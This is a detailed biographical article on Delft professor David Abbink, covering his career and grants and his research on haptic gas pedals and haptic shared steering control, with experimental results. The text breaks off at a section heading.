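# David Abbink: from the haptic gas pedal to a professorship in human-robot interaction at TU Delft

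## Education, posts and grants

David Abbink (Purmerend, 1977) is a Dutch mechanical engineer and professor of human-robot interaction at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft). He began his research career with a gas pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot as the car ahead gets closer. He then broadened his research to shared control, in which a person and a machine both exert forces on the same pedal, steering wheel or joystick. More recently, he has studied how robots affect physical jobs such as nursing and baggage handling. The Dutch Research Council (NWO), the main public funder of science in the Netherlands, awarded him its Stevin Prize in 2024 for the social impact of his research.

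"Haptic" comes from the Greek *haptesthai*, to touch, and in Abbink's work it nearly always refers to forces that a person feels through a machine's controls. Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots act on each other and work together, and Abbink counts cars and planes among the machines. On his TU Delft OpenCourseWare page, *Dr. Ir. David Abbink*, he writes that his main interest is understanding the humans who work with these machines, and adds, "After 13 years of research I still don't understand them".

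### Training

According to the curriculum vitae in his doctoral thesis, *Neuromuscular Analysis of Haptic Gas Pedal Feedback during Car Following* (2006), Abbink started mechanical engineering at Delft in 1995, after secondary school in Heemstede, and finished his master's degree in 2002. During one of those years he also studied philosophy at the University of Amsterdam. He spent three months as an intern with a Professor Kirsch at Case Western Reserve University in the United States.

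Delft researchers Erwin de Vlugt and Alfred Schouten supervised his final project, which dealt with the human arm and contains the idea on which much of the later pedal work is based. Suppose a motor pushes on a handle that somebody is holding. If the person has a position task, which means keeping the hand where it is, the arm stiffens and resists the push. If the person has a force task, which means keeping the force on the handle constant, the arm gives way and the hand moves along. Engineers describe this difference in terms of admittance, which is how far the limb moves in response to a given force. Admittance is low in the position task and high in the force task. Because a limb's response depends on what the person is trying to do, designers of machines that push on people can't treat it as a spring of fixed stiffness.

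In spring 2002 the car maker Nissan started a three-year project on a gas pedal that would inform drivers through touch. Nissan needed people who understood how the ankle and foot behave on a gas pedal, so it asked Delft's BioMechanical Engineering department to take part. Frans van der Helm, later Abbink's doctoral supervisor, recruited him a few months after he graduated. Abbink first declined a PhD place because he wanted time to play music, but he agreed to join the project when Van der Helm let him work four days a week. He started the doctorate after three years. His CV therefore lists him as a research engineer from 2002 to 2005 and as a PhD student only in 2005 and 2006.

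Erwin Boer led a large team that included engineers, behavioural scientists, mathematicians and psychologists from Nissan's research centre and several universities in the United States and Canada. Abbink's closest colleague at Delft was Mark Mulder of the aerospace faculty. (Max Mulder, who also appears in the literature on the pedal, was one of Mark Mulder's supervisors.) Four groups of bachelor's students ran experiments connected with the project, and some of that work was used in the thesis chapters on how well the foot perceives forces and on how drivers respond when the car ahead brakes. Abbink also supervised the master's project of Winfred Mugge, who continued to study how admittance changes with the task and later joined the department.

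Abbink defended the thesis on 11 December 2006, with Van der Helm as first supervisor and Max Mulder as second. Nissan and LUEBEC had supported the research, and Boer sat on the examining committee for LUEBEC.

### Posts

After the defence, Abbink stayed on in mechanical engineering as a research engineer, with a new assignment from Nissan. His TU Delft staff page, *Prof.dr.ir. D.A. (David) Abbink*, lists projects for Nissan from 2002 to 2015 and for the aircraft maker Boeing from 2007 to 2011. It also lists him as leader of the Delft Haptics Lab, the group behind most of his work on shared control.

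He became full professor of Haptic Human-Robot Interaction on 13 February 2018, according to TU Delft's *David Abbink named full professor of Haptic Human-Robot Interaction* (2018). The chair was in the Department of Cognitive Robotics. Abbink uses the term "cognitive robots" for robots that use learning algorithms to cope with varying surroundings, unlike conventional factory robots, which need everything in a fixed place. TU Delft's *Robotics professor, David Abbink to join forces with IDE* (2023) credits him as co-founder of the department and founder of the Human-Robot Interaction group.

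New professors in the Netherlands give a public lecture, and Abbink gave his on 22 March 2019. He argued that the field should work more on robot symbiosis, in which robots work closely with people, and less on robot autonomy. He also had the audience hop on one leg. According to TU Delft's *Inaugural address David Abbink* (2019), he said he wanted to revive the spirit of the Macy Conferences on Cybernetics, held in New York in the 1940s and 1950s, where mathematicians, engineers, physiologists and anthropologists looked for common principles of feedback and control in machines and living things. The conferences are a natural model for Abbink, whose thesis introduces the human body in control engineering terms, with the central nervous system as controller, the muscles as actuators and the receptors in muscles and tendons as sensors.

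By the summer of 2022 he held four leading positions, according to his biography for a talk at HCAIS (2022), an event in Delft. He headed the Delft Haptics Lab and the Human-Robot Interaction section, led AiTech, TU Delft's interdisciplinary research programme on meaningful human control, and was scientific director of FRAIM, a research and innovation centre on the future of physical work.

On 1 November 2023 Abbink took a second post, in the Department of Sustainable Design Engineering at the Faculty of Industrial Design Engineering, and kept the first. He works two days a week at each faculty, for a total of four days, as when he started in 2002. The two deans presented the appointment as a way of tying research and teaching in engineering and design more closely together. Fred van Keulen, then dean on the engineering side, conceded that in practice "there is still much ground to be gained".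 Designers from the faculty were already working with Abbink on several projects about physical work when he was appointed.

Abbink was professor of human-robot interaction and scientific director of FRAIM in September 2026, when the hospital Erasmus MC opened a robotics centre with FRAIM. Erasmus MC's account of the opening, republished as Zorgkrant's *Kloof tussen kansen en praktijk overbrugt door nieuw Robotica Centrum*, gives him both titles. TU Delft lists Ties van Bruinessen as FRAIM's operational director. The latest dated evidence for Abbink's other posts is from 2024. In June of that year, TU Delft's *David Abbink receives Stevin Prize* (2024) still described him as professor in both faculties and scientific director of AiTech. On 1 October the university launched a Centre for Meaningful Human Control, which grew out of AiTech. According to TU Delft's *Launch of the Centre for Meaningful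 Human Control* (2024), he directs it with Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and Arkady Zgonnikov.

The entry for a short conference contribution from March 2026 by Murray-Rust, Rozendaal, Abbink and others lists Murray-Rust and Rozendaal under Industrial Design Engineering, but Abbink under Mechanical Engineering only. This is weak evidence that his design post has changed, because people with two appointments often give just one of them on a paper. TU Delft's news item about the Stevin Prize also omits the word "haptic" from his title, but his staff page keeps it, and nothing suggests that he has a different chair.

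### Personal grants from NWO

Besides funding large programmes, NWO gives grants to individual researchers in three steps, named after Caesar's "veni, vidi, vici". The University of Groningen's *Veni, Vidi, Vici-laureates* says that NWO, the Dutch academy of sciences (KNAW), the universities and the education ministry created the scheme together. It is now called the NWO Talent Programme. A Veni lets a researcher with a recent PhD pursue their own idea. A Vidi is for an experienced researcher who is developing a line of research, and a Vici is for a senior researcher who already has one and wants to build a group around it. Each grant has a limit on the time since the PhD. The University of Groningen's *VICI Grant* lists the limits for the Veni and Vidi, and *NWO-Talent Programme Vici ZonMw*, a call for health researchers reposted on the funding site Fundit, gives the limit for the Vici.

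The higher grants are much scarcer. NWO has awarded more than 5,800 grants since the programme began in 2000, according to Rathenau Instituut's *NWO Talent Programme research grants by university and type of grant*. Vici grants make up 12% of these, or roughly 700. The University of Amsterdam's *Vici grants awarded to four researchers at UvA and Amsterdam UMC* (2026) describes a round in which 39 proposals succeeded nationwide, each for up to five years.

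| Grant | Time since the PhD | Present maximum | Share of grants since 2000 | Abbink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veni | up to 3 years | €320,000 | 56% | 2010 |
| Vidi | up to 8 years | €850,000 | 32% | 2015 |
| Vici | up to 15 years | €1.5 million | 12% | none listed |

The amounts are the current maximums, not what Abbink received. His Veni grant funded the project "Feeling is Believing" from 2010 to 2013, and his Vidi grant funded "Symbiotic Driving" from 2016 to 2021. Both awards came slightly after the time limits, counted from December 2006, probably because the limits apply on the day of the application and the decision comes months later.

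None of his biographies lists a Vici grant. If the fifteen-year limit also applied to him, his eligibility ended in December 2021 unless it was extended.

In 2021 Abbink brought together researchers from several universities to apply for a ten-year grant on the future of work under Zwaartekracht ("gravitation"), an NWO programme for large consortia. NWO rejected the proposal despite good reviews, according to TU Delft's *Who we are*. In 2026 NWO awarded a ten-year grant on the future of physical work. Erasmus MC says its collaboration with FRAIM contributed to that award, but this doesn't make Abbink the holder, and the grant isn't a personal one like the Veni and Vidi. Earlier, from 2011 to 2017, he was one of the principal investigators of H-Haptics, a large programme on touch feedback for people who operate robots from a distance, with 16 PhD students and three postdoctoral researchers.

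### Awards for the thesis and for teaching

Abbink's thesis won the 2006 award for the best Dutch dissertation in movement sciences, according to a speaker biography at hospitalityInside, a trade publication for the hotel industry. Although the thesis is about a car part, much of it deals with the lower leg: what the foot can feel, which muscles work when it holds a pedal, and how the reflexes respond when the pedal pushes.

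He shared his later research prizes with colleagues. He, Bastiaan Petermeijer and Joost de Winter received the 2014 Human Factors Prize of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, an American professional body, for a paper on steering wheels that guide the driver by force. TU Delft's research portal also lists him as a recipient of prizes in 2010 and 2019, both with René van Paassen, an aerospace engineer who had taken part in the Nissan project.

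Abbink won his teaching awards individually, most of them from students. They voted him best teacher of his department for five consecutive years according to an older biography, and seven according to later ones, because the run continued. Some short biographies mention only "his department", but a copy of one of the biographies on AMiner, a database of researchers, identifies it as BioMechanical Engineering, so the run predates his years in Cognitive Robotics. He was also best teacher of the whole faculty in 2013 and 2014. His course "The Human Controller" won an international award for open courseware, which is teaching material that a university puts online for anyone to use for free.

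## The gas pedal that pushes back: supporting a driver without taking over

Nissan wanted the pedal for one task, following another car on a highway. Drivers normally control the gap by eye, so they stop controlling it when they look at the radio or a road sign. Inattention is the main cause of rear-end collisions. Abbink distinguishes between automating the task and supporting it. Automation gives a machine the control authority, meaning command of the control actions, and leaves the driver to supervise. With support, the driver keeps the control authority and gets help. He concedes that there is no strict boundary between the two.

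Adaptive cruise control automates car following. The driver sets a speed, and the system slows the car to keep a constant gap to the car ahead. If this requires braking harder than its limit allows, the system sounds a signal and the driver must take over. Abbink objects that a driver who has only been supervising tends to be inattentive and out of practice at that moment, and may not notice that the system has failed. Some drivers also offset part of the safety gain by driving faster or changing lanes more often.

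Collision warnings leave the driver in control, but they start only when a measured value crosses a threshold. Drivers learn to ignore the beep after false alarms, and a threshold that suits a cautious driver annoys an aggressive one. The beep also doesn't show how quickly the danger is growing. Still, in a 2002 simulator study by John Lee and colleagues, an early warning cut rear-end collisions by 80%. Abbink replies that the drives lasted only 30 minutes, too short for nuisance and false alarms to weaken the effect. The objection is fair, but it also applies to his own experiments, in which a driving trial took about eight minutes.

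His alternative is a continuous signal that drivers feel through the pedal they are already using. A continuous sound would be irritating, and a visual signal is useless to a driver looking elsewhere. *The Effect of Haptic Support Systems on Driver Performance* (Petermeijer, Abbink and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea of using touch to the 1960s, when Fenton built a control stick that helped drivers follow another car. In 1990 Janssen and Nilsson tested a gas pedal that pushed back when the driver came too close. It seemed to improve car following, but the participants judged it undesirable.

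### From the gap to the pedal

The pedal system has three parts: sensors that measure the gap and the relative speed, a rule that turns these measurements into a pedal setting, and a motor that changes how the pedal feels. Nissan's research centre and an American university developed the sensors and chose the motor for the prototype car. Abbink's colleague Mark Mulder led the work on the rule, which was the subject of his own thesis, *Haptic Gas Pedal Feedback for Active Car-Following Support* (2007).

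The rule uses two quantities:

- time headway = gap ÷ own speed
- inverse time-to-contact = relative speed ÷ gap

A car travelling at 28 m/s, about 100 km/h, with a time headway of 1 second is 28 m behind the car ahead. If the car ahead slows by 2 m/s and neither car changes speed again, they will touch in 28 ÷ 2 = 14 seconds. The inverse time-to-contact is 2 ÷ 28, or about 0.07 per second. Abbink gives it a minus sign when the gap is closing. Engineers prefer the inverse because it is zero when the two speeds match, whereas the time-to-contact is then infinite.

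The example also shows why headway alone is a poor signal. One second after the car ahead has slowed, the gap is still 26 m and the headway has only fallen from 1 to 0.93 seconds. The inverse time-to-contact changes as soon as the speeds differ. It also rises faster for a driver who follows closely. At a headway of half a second, the same slowing leaves 7 seconds to contact instead of 14.

An ordinary gas pedal acts as a spring. In the Delft simulator, it took 20 newtons to start moving the pedal and 36 to press it to the floor. Mulder's rule makes the spring stiffer as the inverse time-to-contact becomes more critical, and it strengthens this effect at short headways. As the stiffness increases, the pedal pushes harder against a motionless foot, and resistance builds quickly if the driver tries to accelerate. Mulder also tried a rule that used headway alone and one that added a force instead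 of stiffness, but according to Abbink, neither worked as well.

If the driver keeps the force on the pedal constant, the stiffer pedal lifts the foot, the car slows, the relative speed falls towards zero and the extra stiffness disappears. The driver has then matched the speed of the car ahead without working anything out. A driver who wants to overtake can press harder. The prototype never brakes, and its forces must stay small enough for the driver to overrule. Otherwise, the support would become automation.

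When both cars drive at the same speed, the inverse time-to-contact is zero whatever the gap, so under this rule the pedal feels the same at 20 m as at 50 m. The designers deliberately left the choice of distance to the driver, because people differ in what they find comfortable.

### How the foot gives way

The pedal can guide a driver only if the foot gives way. Abbink therefore needed to know the foot's admittance, or how far it moves in response to a given force, as he had for the arm in his master's project. Drivers can change this admittance a great deal, but when the force varies more than about ten times a second, the mass of the foot dominates and their intentions hardly matter. A driver who distrusts the pedal tenses the shin and calf muscles together, which keeps the foot in place but tires it. A high admittance means the driver is letting the pedal guide the foot.

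Two kinds of sensor in the leg affect admittance through reflexes. Muscle spindles lie among the muscle fibres and respond to stretch, and their reflex usually makes the muscle resist. Golgi tendon organs lie where muscle and tendon meet and respond to force. Their reflex usually relaxes the muscle when the force rises, so the limb gives way. Both signals travel only to the spinal cord and back. Abbink puts the delay at about 50 milliseconds (40 in his later chapters), compared with 200 to 500 for a response to something the driver sees. At 28 m/s, a car covers 1.4 m in 50 milliseconds and between 5.6 and 14 m in the time a visual response takes.

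Drivers should also be able to feel the force, and Abbink found no published measurements of how small a force the foot can detect. He and Van der Helm asked eight people to hold a pedal down with 25 newtons and report whether they felt a small extra push. People noticed the slowest pushes almost every time at 8 newtons in socks, 10 in sneakers and 14 in hard-soled bowling shoes. The team used these values to scale the pedal's stiffness.

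For a second study, the students N. den Haak and P. Overes measured muscle activity in the lower leg at different pedal positions and forces. A relaxed foot presses an ordinary pedal about halfway down, but highway driving requires pressing it only about a quarter of the way. The shin muscle therefore has to hold the foot up, and to Abbink's surprise, the calf muscles tense against it. He thinks this explains why drivers get shin cramps on long trips, and he suggests making ordinary pedals about 10 newtons heavier to press.

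### Following a car by sight and by touch

In the main experiment, ten drivers aged 20 to 23 sat in their socks in front of a 17-inch screen that showed a straight road and a car ahead. The simulator had a gas pedal but no brake and no steering wheel. The drivers had to stay 1 second behind the other car at about 100 km/h while its speed varied unpredictably. They did this by sight only, by sight with the haptic pedal switched on, and by touch only, with the screen off.

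Abbink wanted to measure how the drivers responded to the car ahead and, at the same time, how their feet responded to force, which is called admittance. He added small random pushes to the pedal and built the pushes and the speed changes of the car ahead from sine waves with no frequency in common. Pedal movement at the frequencies of the speed changes had to be a response to the car ahead, and movement at the frequencies of the pushes gave him the admittance. He knew of no earlier method for measuring admittance during another control task. The drivers also did every condition without the pushes, which showed that the pushes hardly affected the driving as long as the screen was on.

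With the haptic pedal on, the drivers kept their headway and inverse time-to-contact about as steady as before, but they moved the pedal less and used their leg muscles less. They apparently used the pedal's help to reduce their effort instead of improving their performance. Abbink sees this as typical of drivers, who stop improving once a situation is acceptable.

Abbink acknowledges that some of the drop in muscle activity may have occurred because the haptic pedal was heavier on average. The earlier study had shown that a heavier pedal reduces shin muscle activity. The experiment didn't include a condition with a heavier ordinary pedal, which would have separated this effect from that of the haptic feedback.

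Admittance rose when the haptic pedal was on, as he had predicted. It even exceeded the level the same people reached when he asked them to keep a constant force on the pedal. That comparison is weak, because the foot moved about four times as much during driving, and limbs give way more easily in larger movements. The comparison between driving with and without the haptic pedal is more reliable, because pedal movements were smaller with it on, which should have lowered admittance if anything.

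Abbink excluded two of the ten drivers from the analysis because their admittance did not rise, and suggested that they needed more training. A rise in admittance was his main hypothesis, so excluding them makes the effect look more consistent than it was. A better summary is that eight of the ten drivers gave way to the pedal.

With the screen off, drivers could follow the other car by touch alone for about 90 seconds. With neither sight nor the haptic pedal, nobody completed a run. Each driver did eight runs by touch, half of them with the small random pushes. There were three crashes, all in runs with the pushes, which can mask the signal from the pedal. In eight other cases the driver fell back to a headway of more than 2.5 seconds.

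Drift is expected under Mulder's rule. The pedal conveys changes in relative speed, so a driver with the screen off can match the other car's speed but can't feel how far away it is. Also conveying distance would reduce the drift, but Abbink advises against it because it would stop drivers from choosing their own headway and might encourage them to look away more.

The test is less informative about ordinary distraction. With the screen off, the drivers were still concentrating on the car ahead, and they found driving that way uncomfortable. Someone on the phone is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Mulder tested this kind of distraction in one experiment and found no significant benefit from the pedal. Abbink, Mulder and colleagues later published the screen-off experiment as a journal article, *Measuring neuromuscular control dynamics during car following with continuous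 haptic feedback* (2011).

### Dividing the work between eyes and reflexes

These measurements do not show how much of the driving the reflexes did. To estimate this, Abbink built a mathematical model of the driver and fitted it to the data from the remaining eight people. One part represents control by sight:

visual command = P × change in gap + D × relative speed

The gains P and D express how strongly the driver reacts, and each term has its own delay. The other part represents the leg, with its mass, muscle stiffness and reflexes. For the Golgi tendon organs, a positive gain means the reflex relaxes the muscle when the force rises, and a negative gain means it tenses the muscle.

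| Task | Mean gain of the Golgi tendon reflex |
|---|---|
| Hold the pedal still | −0.81 |
| Relax | 0.56 |
| Keep the force constant | 1.78 |
| Drive by sight | −0.01 |
| Drive by sight and touch | 1.24 |
| Drive by touch only (six drivers) | 2.24 |

The gain rose in all eight drivers when the haptic pedal came on. The gain for holding the pedal still was negative. Theorists had predicted that this reflex could reverse, but according to Abbink nobody had yet supported the prediction with experiments and a detailed model.

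The visual gain D, the response to relative speed, fell in every driver, from 1.39 to 0.89 on average. Abbink writes that the visual gain P also fell in every driver, but his table shows that it fell in six, stayed the same in one and rose in one. So the consistent change is that drivers relied less on their eyes for information about relative speed, which the pedal also supplies.

He concludes that the spinal cord took over part of the work, but the evidence is indirect. The muscle recordings were too noisy to use in the fit, and the reflex gains are only the values that best reproduce the movements. He acknowledges that much of the movement was also slow enough for responses to sight and touch to contribute. Two findings support his reading. A model without the Golgi tendon reflex fitted the simple pedal tasks worse, and Mulder's group had separately found that drivers responded faster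 with the haptic pedal.

### When the car ahead brakes hard

A pedal that pushes back could be dangerous in an emergency. A sudden push that stretched the calf muscles might trigger a reflex, like the kick when a doctor taps the tendon below the knee. The foot might then stamp on the gas just when the driver should let go. Abbink, Van der Helm and Boer tested this with five drivers aged 19 to 22, who followed half a second behind another car. After 42 to 50 seconds, that car braked at 5 m/s². The drivers had no brake pedal, so they couldn't avoid a collision and could only soften it by releasing the gas.

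The muscle recordings showed no stretch reflex, even when the researchers pushed the pedal back without warning with about 50 newtons, far more abruptly than the system could in traffic. The haptic pedal did not significantly change how quickly drivers released it. It significantly reduced the speed at impact only in a separate analysis of the runs in which the car ahead had driven fairly steadily before braking. Overall, Abbink concludes that the pedal neither helped nor harmed, because at such a short distance drivers react to what they see.

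With only five drivers, the test could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction. The drivers were also watching the screen and knew that the car might brake. The case for the pedal is strongest when the driver is looking away, which this experiment did not test.

During ordinary following, before the braking, drivers adjusted to small changes in the speed of the car ahead. These corrections kept the distance steadier, but the drivers would have done as well or better on the measures of relative speed by keeping a constant speed. The haptic pedal reduced effort and variations in relative speed when the speed changes were large, but made no significant difference when they were small.

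Abbink acknowledges other limits. All the Delft experiments on car following took place at about 100 km/h, and in the main one the car ahead changed speed so often that most drivers on a real road would have overtaken it or dropped back. Mulder found smaller benefits at headways of 1 and 1.5 seconds than at half a second. He also tested the same drivers in a more realistic simulator and got similar results, which makes the missing steering wheel less worrying. But Abbink did not study whether people would tire of the pedal over months or drive more recklessly because they felt safer. He wanted tests on a track before anyone sold it. Petermeijer and colleagues later warned that drivers who get used to guiding forces may do worse when the system switches off.

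### Nissan's Distance Control Assist

Nissan was testing a related system on the road before Abbink finished his thesis. In March 2006, Automotive Fleet (2006) relayed an Associated Press report that the company was developing a gas pedal that rises against the driver's foot when sensors detect a possible collision. The next month, Kuge, Yamamura and colleagues (2006) published a field test of a research prototype in *Study on Driver's Car Following Abilities Based on an Active Haptic Support Function*. Its pedal force depended on time headway and time-to-collision, which are closely related to the quantities in Mulder's rule, but the prototype also slowed the car by itself. Drivers who normally followed closely kept a longer, steadier headway with it and reported a lower workload.

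The production version, Distance Control Assist, first appeared on the Nissan Fuga in December 2007, according to The Auto Channel (2009). Nissan presented it as the world's first system of its kind, the NZ Herald reported. A radar in the front bumper measures the distance to the car ahead and its relative speed, according to Nissan's *Intelligent Distance Control*, which describes the system under a later name. If the driver is pressing the gas when the car gets too close, a motor moves the pedal upwards. If the driver lets go, the car brakes by itself, and Nissan says it stops if the car ahead stops. In a field test described in *Development and Evaluation of a Distance Control Assist System*, drivers braked less often with the system than without it.

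In Abbink's terms, the product supports drivers while they press the gas pedal and automates the braking once they let go. His own prototype provided only the support, and designing a production system was outside the scope of the research project.

The two efforts shared people as well as ideas. Boer, who led the research project, co-wrote the field test paper with Kuge, and Abbink thanks Kuge, Yamamura and another co-author, Nic Ward, in his thesis. It is therefore reasonable to see Distance Control Assist as a product of the same research effort at Nissan, though this doesn't show that the Fuga used Mulder's rule or Abbink's findings about the foot. Petermeijer and colleagues, including Abbink and Mulder, describe Distance Control Assist simply as Nissan's in their list of haptic systems that had reached the market.

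## Sharing control through touch: the work of the Delft Haptics Lab

Stiffening a gas pedal can only hold a driver back, not drive the car. A motor on the steering wheel can turn it both ways, so it can support the driver lightly, firmly or so strongly that it effectively takes over. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) presented this in *Haptic shared control* as a general way for people and automation to work together. Both exert forces on the same control, and its position remains the direct input to the vehicle or robot.

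### Two forces on one wheel

A simple illustration treats the driver's arms and the guidance motor as two springs attached to a wheel that otherwise turns freely. The driver wants to steer straight ahead, at 0°, and the guidance is set to 6°. The wheel settles at the average of the two angles, weighted by stiffness:

wheel angle = (driver stiffness × driver's angle + guidance stiffness × guidance angle) ÷ total stiffness

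If the driver's arms are twice as stiff as the guidance, the wheel settles at (2 × 0 + 1 × 6) ÷ 3 = 2°. If the driver relaxes until the guidance is twice as stiff as the arms, it settles at 4°. Real arms also have mass and reflexes, and a real wheel has a centring force, but the same principle applies. Drivers shift authority by tensing or relaxing, as they did with the pedal. Designers shift it by changing the guidance's stiffness, which Abbink and his co-authors call the level of haptic authority. They also proposed raising this level smoothly when a situation becomes critical. As with the pedal, the driver must still be able to overrule the motor.

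With adaptive cruise control, by contrast, either the driver or the machine controls the speed at any one time, which researchers call traded control. Another alternative is to blend the driver's and the computer's commands in software. If the driver steers at 0° and the computer at 6°, equal weights turn the front wheels by 3° while the steering wheel stays at 0°. The driver can't feel the computer's contribution and can't cancel it by holding the wheel straight. Abbink and colleagues add that blending changes how the car responds to the steering wheel, which could leave drivers less skilled when the automation fails.

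They wanted people to stay in control, receive continuous feedback about the automation, interact with it continuously, and perform better or work less hard as a result. Experiments had already shown short-term improvements in performance and reductions in effort. But they acknowledged that there was little evidence on trust, overreliance or loss of skill, and that most studies compared haptic support with manual control rather than with automation. Abbink's Veni grant, "Feeling is Believing", supported his part in this work.

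### A definition that covers more than steering

Researchers in surgery, driving and brain-controlled wheelchairs were using the term "shared control" for different things, so Abbink, Mark Mulder and Tom Carlson founded a committee on the subject within the engineering organisation IEEE. IEEE SMC's *Honest Evaluations of Shared Human-Machine Control Systems* (2016) dates the founding to 2012, and by the time it was published the committee had 109 members.

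In *A topology of shared control systems* (2018), Abbink, Carlson and colleagues proposed a common definition of shared control. People and robots share control when they act together, at the same time, in a cycle of perceiving and acting, on a dynamic task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. This definition includes exoskeletons and intelligent wheelchairs. It excludes traded control and warning systems, which help a person perceive danger but don't act. People and robots can share decisions and plans as well as forces. For example, a brain-controlled wheelchair can share the decision to turn with its user, provided it announces its choice early enough for the user to change it.

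The paper also set out principles for designing and testing such systems. Each party should perceive directly how the other is influencing the outcome, without waiting for the vehicle to respond. The authors expected the greatest safety benefit where conditions can quickly exceed what the robot was designed for, so researchers should also test systems in conditions beyond their design. The authors admitted that they had often followed a "rather self-confirming approach" themselves by testing support only on the tasks it was built for.

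Surgical robots show how the methods differ. ROBODOC mills bone by itself while the surgeon supervises. With the RIO arm, the surgeon moves the cutting tool and feels resistance only when it starts to leave the planned area. Some experimental systems move the instruments along with a beating heart, so that the surgeon can work on a still image. The authors class this as blending, because the surgeon doesn't continuously feel what the controller is doing.

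### Remote robots and symbiotic driving

The H-Haptics programme dealt with remote work in which an operator moves a control device and a robot arm elsewhere follows. Guiding forces on the device can help, but they depend on a computer model of the remote surroundings. If the model puts an object in the wrong place, the forces lead the operator there.

Two Delft master's students worked on such problems while H-Haptics was running, with Abbink on their examining committees. In *Robustness of Haptic Shared Control Against Model Inaccuracies During Telemanipulation*, Van Oosterhout (2012) studied guidance based on inaccurate models. In *The Effect of Online Adaptation on Conflicts in Haptic Shared Control*, De Jonge (2012) studied whether guidance that adapts during the task changes the conflicts between operator and machine.

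Abbink's Vidi project, "Symbiotic Driving", applied the idea of adaptation to cars. A driver who pushes against the guidance also shows the system where they want to go. The system can use these corrections to change its target path, while the driver learns from the forces how the system behaves. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) calls this two-way learning "symbiotic driving". The Vidi grant also supported the 2018 paper on definitions.

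### What happens when steering support disappears

The experiment that won Petermeijer, Abbink and De Winter the 2014 Human Factors Prize compared continuous steering support with support that started only when a driver strayed. They put 32 drivers in a simulator on an empty, winding road with a single 3.6 m lane. The car held its speed at 100 km/h automatically, so the drivers only had to steer and click a button whenever a red square appeared.

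Each participant drove for about seven minutes in each of five conditions. One had no support. In two others, the motor pushed only when the system predicted that the car would be more than 0.5 m from the lane centre one second later. The simpler version stopped pushing once the predicted error fell below 0.5 m, and the other continued until the predicted error was within 0.1 m. The last two conditions had continuous guidance, at normal and double strength. Near the end of each drive, the support switched off without warning, 41 m before a curve. The participants knew this could happen, but not when.

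| Support | Average distance from lane centre (cm) | Largest distance in a similar curve before shutdown (cm) | Largest distance after shutdown (cm) | Satisfaction (−2 to +2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 44.4 | 45.8 | 0.50 |
| Beyond 0.5 m only | 21.2 | 42.0 | 46.1 | −0.01 |
| Beyond 0.5 m, then back to 0.1 m | 18.5 | 36.7 | 47.6 | 0.22 |
| Continuous | 16.3 | 33.7 | 56.3 | 0.65 |
| Continuous, double strength | 14.4 | 26.5 | 68.1 | 0.30 |

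Continuous guidance kept drivers closest to the centre, but those with the strongest guidance strayed furthest when it stopped. The two threshold systems, which acted only when needed, had no clear after-effect. All four systems prevented the largest errors about equally well. Drivers found normal continuous guidance significantly more satisfying than the simpler threshold system, which some called annoying and hard to interpret.

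The after-effects were brief, and the team argued that they were less dangerous than driving without continuous support. After the shutdown, drivers who had used the strongest guidance came, on average, within 3.7 seconds of crossing a lane line, compared with 2.4 seconds for unsupported drivers. This comparison doesn't show that the after-effects were harmless, because the 2.4 seconds is the lowest point in six and a half minutes of driving, while the 3.7 seconds comes from a single curve. In that curve, the figure for unsupported drivers was 5.2 seconds.

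Petermeijer and colleagues surveyed 70 studies of haptic driver support and found that guidance generally improved performance over unaided driving. Only ten of the studies used real vehicles, though, and the authors called for research on use over longer periods.

In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (2017), Melman and colleagues found that continuous guidance led people to drive 7 km/h faster on average. Drivers did not speed up significantly when the guidance faded out at high speeds or worked only beyond a set distance from the lane centre. Both designs still improved lane keeping.

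### When driver and machine disagree

The main objection to haptic shared control is that drivers can end up fighting the wheel. In the spring illustration, a driver who insists on 0° has to keep pushing against guidance set to 6°. In the prize-winning experiment, some drivers resisted the motor when the guidance was doubled in strength, while others almost let go. A driver who let go completely would still have stayed an average of 15.8 cm from the centre, closer than the average unsupported driver. Strong guidance can therefore encourage the passivity that shared control should prevent.

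A conflict can also cause a crash. When Griffiths and Gillespie placed objects in the middle of the path their guidance followed, drivers hit more of them with the guidance than without it. Switching the system off temporarily, for instance when the driver uses the turn indicator, would solve this, but drivers sometimes forget to indicate.

Abbink and colleagues describe several remedies from their laboratory. Their first steering system cut corners as people do, instead of keeping the car in the lane centre, but drivers still sometimes fought it. For lane changes, Tsoi and others let the system switch to a new target path when the surroundings allowed it and the driver pushed hard enough. Changing lanes felt like pushing the car over a small hill, and using the turn indicator made the hill less steep. Drivers could then change lanes comfortably and keep the benefits of lane support.

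Della Penna and others developed a system to help drivers avoid sudden obstacles. It made the steering wheel less stiff around the angle that led straight into the obstacle, so steering away became easier, but the driver chose which way to go. In a simulator, it reduced crashes and steering effort, and drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner than without support.

Later studies continued to vary when and how strongly the wheel pushes. Zwaan (2018) did this in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, a master's project supervised by Abbink and Petermeijer. In a collaboration with Volvo, Roozendaal, Johansson and colleagues (2020) compared three designs for truck drivers.

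### Modelling how drivers judge risk

Drivers have less reason to fight a system that steers roughly as they would. Building such a system requires a model of human driving, and most models covered only one situation, such as following a car or taking a curve. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, proposed a single rule for many situations. Their model uses two maps, one of where the driver believes the car may be in the next moments and one of how bad it would be for the car to be there.

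perceived risk = sum over all positions of (believed probability × consequence)

Cosmos' *Can robot cars drive more like us?* uses the example of a road edge with a cliff or grass beside it. Suppose the probability of leaving the road is 1%, and the consequence counts as 10 for grass and 1,000 for a cliff. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.1 for grass and 10 for the cliff. A driver who accepts a risk of up to 1 has reason to slow down or steer away only from the cliff.

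The model acts only to keep perceived risk below a threshold, not to find the safest or most accurate path. This fits Abbink's earlier observation that drivers stop improving a situation once it is acceptable. The model reproduced human-like behaviour in seven scenarios: curves of different radii, lanes of different widths, obstacles, roadside objects, car following, overtaking and oncoming traffic. The team used simulations, an experiment with human drivers and comparisons with published studies. The results support the model as a description of driver behaviour, but they don't show that guidance based on it reduces conflicts at the wheel. Kolekar developed the work further in his doctoral thesis, *Driver's Risk Field* (2021), supervised by Abbink.

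### The case for switching instead

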